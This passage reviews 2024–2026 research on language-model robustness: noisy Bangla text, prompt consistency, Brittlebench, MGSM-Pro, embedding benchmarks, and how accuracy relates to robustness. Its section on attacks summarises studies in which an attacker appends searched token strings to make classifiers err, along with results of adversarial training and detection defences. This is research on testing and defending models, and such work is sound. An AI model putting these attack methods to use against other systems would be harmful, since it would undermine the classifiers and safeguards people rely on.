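High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee resilience to noise. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) compared encoders, which label each word in a sentence, with large language models, which wrote out their answers. The task was to detect events in Bangla news, for example by finding the word that reports an attack or a disaster. The encoders did better on clean text but lost much more accuracy on noisy text. The noise consisted of real errors in automatic speech transcripts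 and simulated typing errors in 10% to 40% of the words. The language models' advantage in resilience was greatest when the noise corrupted the word that signals the event.

The gap between the encoders and the language models may partly reflect size. The encoders had 110 to 550 million parameters, the language models had 1 to 8 billion, and larger language models were more robust to noise. Training on both clean text and speech transcripts helped the encoders most and considerably narrowed the gap, so much of their weakness may have come from never having seen transcription errors. Adding definitions of the events to the language models' training prompts raised their scores on noisy text but didn't consistently reduce the drop from clean text.

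## Do the four properties improve together as models become more capable?

Larger language models performed better on noisy Bangla news, and more capable models may improve on several kinds of robustness at once. If this were generally true, trade-offs would matter less with each new generation of models. The evidence for it is strongest for output consistency and weakest for resistance to attacks.

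### Accuracy and consistency

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that once a model has mastered a task, it will answer consistently without special training. They gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. They tested each question in 24 ways, combining two phrasings, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures. Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, performance explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency.

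A model that is almost always right must usually give the same answer, so some of the link between accuracy and consistency is automatic. The random baseline, *p*²⁴ for a model with accuracy *p*, estimates the size of this effect. On film reviews, where accuracy was 95–97%, the baseline was 33–54%, but the models answered consistently on 81–94% of the reviews. On BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, their consistency exceeded the baseline by an average of 63 percentage points.

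The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it treats every question as equally hard. Suppose a model knows the answers to 84% of yes-or-no questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 92%, which gives a baseline of 14%, but the model answers 84% of the questions consistently. It beats the baseline by 70 points only because its errors are confined to the questions it guesses on.

The 92.4% also mostly reflects differences between datasets. In the published scores, about 87% of the variance in performance is between datasets and only 13% is between models on the same dataset. The result therefore shows that models are steadier on easy tests than on hard ones, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues set out to show, but it is much weaker evidence that a better model is steadier on the same test.

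An analysis of ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, compares performance and robustness across 14 models. The correlation between the two is 0.98 on a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, but −0.11 on FinQA, a set of financial questions. The negative correlation is mainly due to Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 4% on FinQA but had the highest robustness, 63%. Without this model, the correlation is 0.61. ToRR measures robustness by how much a question's score varies between versions, so a model that fails every version counts as robust.

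Models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. On BoolQ, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller one on 56%.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out closed models because of the cost, and they did not test strong attacks. They suggest that researchers may need to spend less effort measuring robustness, since it is likely to improve with performance. Cutting back seems premature even for harmless edits, because the models gave inconsistent answers on 6–19% of the film reviews, the easiest of the six datasets.

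### Better prompts and steadier answers

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across prompts. A language model rewrote each of 12,000 instructions ten times, for example by adding typos or unrelated background, or by changing the tone. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 originals and rewrites, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with a higher average score tended to have a lower standard deviation across their 11 versions (*R*² = 0.70).

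Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but only one model answered the prompts, so the result is not evidence of how robustness changes with model size. Part of the link between the average score and the standard deviation is also arithmetic. If ten versions of an instruction score 90 and an eleventh scores 20, the low score reduces the average from 90 to 84 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 20.

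They then built a program that makes prompts steadier by adding technical terms and explicit directions. The program reduced variation in all six kinds of task they tested. The average score for code rose from 77.2 to 83.2. But scores fell in two kinds of task, from 78.9 to 72.6 for creative writing and from 83.5 to 81.5 for health questions, even though quality and steadiness were positively correlated across the 12,000 instructions.

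### Noise that larger models still don't ignore

*Brittlebench* tested eight models, including two commercial ones, on six multiple-choice exams. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost to the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over the exams. Word-level noise includes typos and split words, and padding adds characters such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.

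| Model | Word-level noise | Padding | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |

Robustness improves slowly with model size. Llama 3.1 70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B version but lost only a quarter less accuracy to word-level noise. Resistance to one type of edit also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Llama 3.1 8B lost no accuracy to paraphrases but 21.6 points to padding, while GPT-5 lost more to paraphrases than to padding. The paraphrases may have been unusually easy, since GPT-4o wrote them and may have standardised the language. When Claude Opus 4.5 was allowed to reason in writing,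 its accuracy rose, but its average loss across three kinds of word-level noise fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

*Brittlebench* concludes that robustness "cannot be inferred from mean performance alone", which seems to contradict Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. *Brittlebench* splits the variance in correctness into a part due to some questions being harder than others and a part due to changes in the prompt. Its brittleness score is the second part as a share of the total:

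$$\Pi = \frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

A model might answer 90% of questions correctly in every version and the other 10% correctly in half of their versions. Its brittleness score would be 53%. A second model might get 40% right in every version, 40% wrong in every version, and the remaining 20% right in half of their versions. Its score would be only 20%, although twice as many of its answers are unstable. As models master an exam, the brittleness score can rise while the number of unstable answers falls, so the losses in the table are better evidence than the scores.

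Among small models, the larger ones may not be any more robust to changes in how a prompt is written. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy across four ways of writing a prompt. The correlation between model size and this gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the benchmark, and none was statistically significant.

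Their results also include an exception to the rule that easy tasks are robust. In five of the models, moving the instruction away from the text lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points on two simple tasks, sorting news by topic and judging the sentiment of a sentence. The same change had little effect on two reasoning tests. Accuracy on one of those tests was already too low to fall much, but on the other it was 70–90%, so it could have fallen much further. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that a single sentence without an instruction beside it may look like text to continue, whereas a longer question makes the task clear.

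### New numbers, new languages and rewritten texts

*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) changed the names and numbers in 248 school mathematics problems, sometimes added an irrelevant sentence, and tested the problems in nine languages. Changing the numbers changes the right answer, so a model's answer has to depend on the new numbers but not on the irrelevant sentence.

In the Gemma 3 family, relative loss of accuracy grew with model size across the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter models, but in the GPT-OSS family the larger model lost less. Newer models generally did better than older ones. When problems had new numbers and an added irrelevant sentence, Gemini 3.0 Pro's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 85.4%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 85.4% to 71.1%. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 79.1% to 71.4%, ending about level with Gemini 2.5 Flash despite starting lower. Memorised problems and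 harder arithmetic could each explain part of these losses.

Edits also reduced accuracy more in languages with less training data. The typical model lost 4 to 5 points in Chinese and 12 to 14 points in Twi, a language of Ghana. This suggests that weakness to edits and weakness in less familiar languages can occur together.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that overall reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. They scored 15 models on how consistently they carried out tasks, how well they coped with faults and rewording, and how well they predicted their own failures.

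An embedding model can handle one kind of change to a text well and another badly. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) tested 16 embedding models on texts that a language model had reworded, lengthened, shortened or translated. Changes in length barely affected Llama-Nemotron-8B, but its score on English datasets fell by 12.6 points when each text was translated into a different, randomly chosen language. The models' rankings for each type of change stayed similar when Frank and Afli split the datasets in half, so these differences are probably not due to chance.

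In three model families, larger versions scored higher on both the original and the rewritten English texts, but the gap between the two scores stayed at about five points. Robustness therefore improved with size if measured by the score on rewritten text, but not if measured by the loss from rewriting. Larger models did handle changes of language better.

### Attacks on larger models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models classified texts, for example as spam or not spam. The attacker added a short string of tokens to each text, and the main attack searched for the string most likely to cause an error.

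Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task of comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early account of this work, reported that chance differences between training runs could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes of increasing it tenfold.

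Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or rose, rather than falling as Kumar and Mishra describe.

Larger models were also more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training against strings at the end of the text, they kept most of their protection when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected against strings at the beginning.

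If attacker and defender both double their computation, the attacker gains at every model size tested. The attacker's advantage shrinks as models grow, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually disappear if the trend continues. They are extrapolating from tests on classifiers with one kind of attack and one defence.

### An early direct test

In 2024, Yang and colleagues directly compared adversarial and OOD robustness in Llama 2 and Mixtral. They tested the defence that inspects an input for tampering and a remedy for unfamiliar data, in which the model rewrites each input to resemble a set of examples. They applied each remedy to both adversarial and OOD inputs. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

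| Remedy | Test | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against attacks | PromptRobust (attacks) | −9.2 | −19.1 | +5.3 |
| Defence against attacks | AdvGLUE++ (attacks) | +1.2 | −7.2 | −1.2 |
| Defence against attacks | Product reviews (unfamiliar) | +6.0 | +4.8 | +4.0 |
| Defence against attacks | Medical diagnosis (unfamiliar) | −0.5 | −1.5 | +6.6 |
| Rewriting | Product reviews (unfamiliar) | −4.0 | −0.5 | +4.3 |
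| Rewriting | Medical diagnosis (unfamiliar) | unclear | −5.0 | +4.0 |
| Rewriting | PromptRobust (attacks) | −0.4 | +3.5 | −11.0 |
| Rewriting | AdvGLUE++ (attacks) | +7.6 | −1.2 | +5.8 |

The unclear entry is probably a misprint. The paper reports 60.0% accuracy and 16.0% recall, but the two figures are equal in every other result for this test. If the correct accuracy is 16.0%, the gain is 2 points.

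Neither remedy helped more often on the problem it was designed for than on the other. The defence against attacks improved accuracy in two of six cases on attacks and in four of six on unfamiliar data. Rewriting improved accuracy in three of six cases on both problems. Even Mixtral's gain on PromptRobust came mostly from one type of attack, where accuracy rose from 48.8% to 86.0%. Accuracy fell by 5 and 10 percentage points on two other types.

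These mixed results produced the neutral, negative and positive slopes for the three models. Each slope combines four pairs of tests, but the pairs reuse the same few strategies, so the data points aren't independent. Yang and colleagues also rescaled each test so that the worst strategy scored 0 and the best scored 1. For Llama2-13b, this gave a 6-point spread on 100 medical cases the same weight as a 23-point spread on PromptRobust. The three slopes therefore can't show that the relationship depends on a model's size or design.

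### How properties can rise together and still conflict

Two properties can improve together across models even if every training method trades one for the other within each model. Suppose a model's accuracy is *c* + *t* on attacked inputs and *c* − *t* on unfamiliar data, where *c* depends on the model's general capability and *t* on its training against attacks. This table uses invented numbers and lists accuracy on attacked inputs first, then accuracy on unfamiliar data.

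| Model | No training against attacks | Mild training | Strong training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (*c* = 50) | 45%, 55% | 50%, 50% | 55%, 45% |
| Medium (*c* = 65) | 60%, 70% | 65%, 65% | 70%, 60% |
| Large (*c* = 80) | 75%, 85% | 80%, 80% | 85%, 75% |

Along each row, every gain against attacks costs an equal loss on unfamiliar data. Down each column, both figures rise. Across all nine versions, the correlation between the two is

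$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(c) - \operatorname{Var}(t)}{\operatorname{Var}(c) + \operatorname{Var}(t)} = \frac{150 - 16.7}{150 + 16.7} = 0.80.$$

The sign of the correlation depends on which models a researcher compares. If the three values of *c* were 62, 65 and 68, the correlation would be −0.47, even though the trade-off inside every model would be the same. Studies will tend to find that the properties rise together when the models differ widely in capability, and that they conflict when the models are similarly capable but trained differently. When the two effects are about equally strong, they cancel out, as may have happened in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of refusals.

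Switching to a new model can similarly hide accuracy lost through training against attacks. If a developer replaces the medium model, which had no such training, with the large, strongly trained one, accuracy rises from 60% to 85% on attacked inputs and from 70% to 75% on unfamiliar data. Without that training, the large model would have scored 85% on unfamiliar data, so the training lowered its accuracy there by 10 points.

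The example depends on the trade-off being equally large at every model size, which it may not be. Testing this would require applying the same training to models of several sizes and measuring all four properties before and after. Howe and colleagues did this for clean accuracy and robustness to attacks, but did not measure robustness to paraphrases, typos or new domains.
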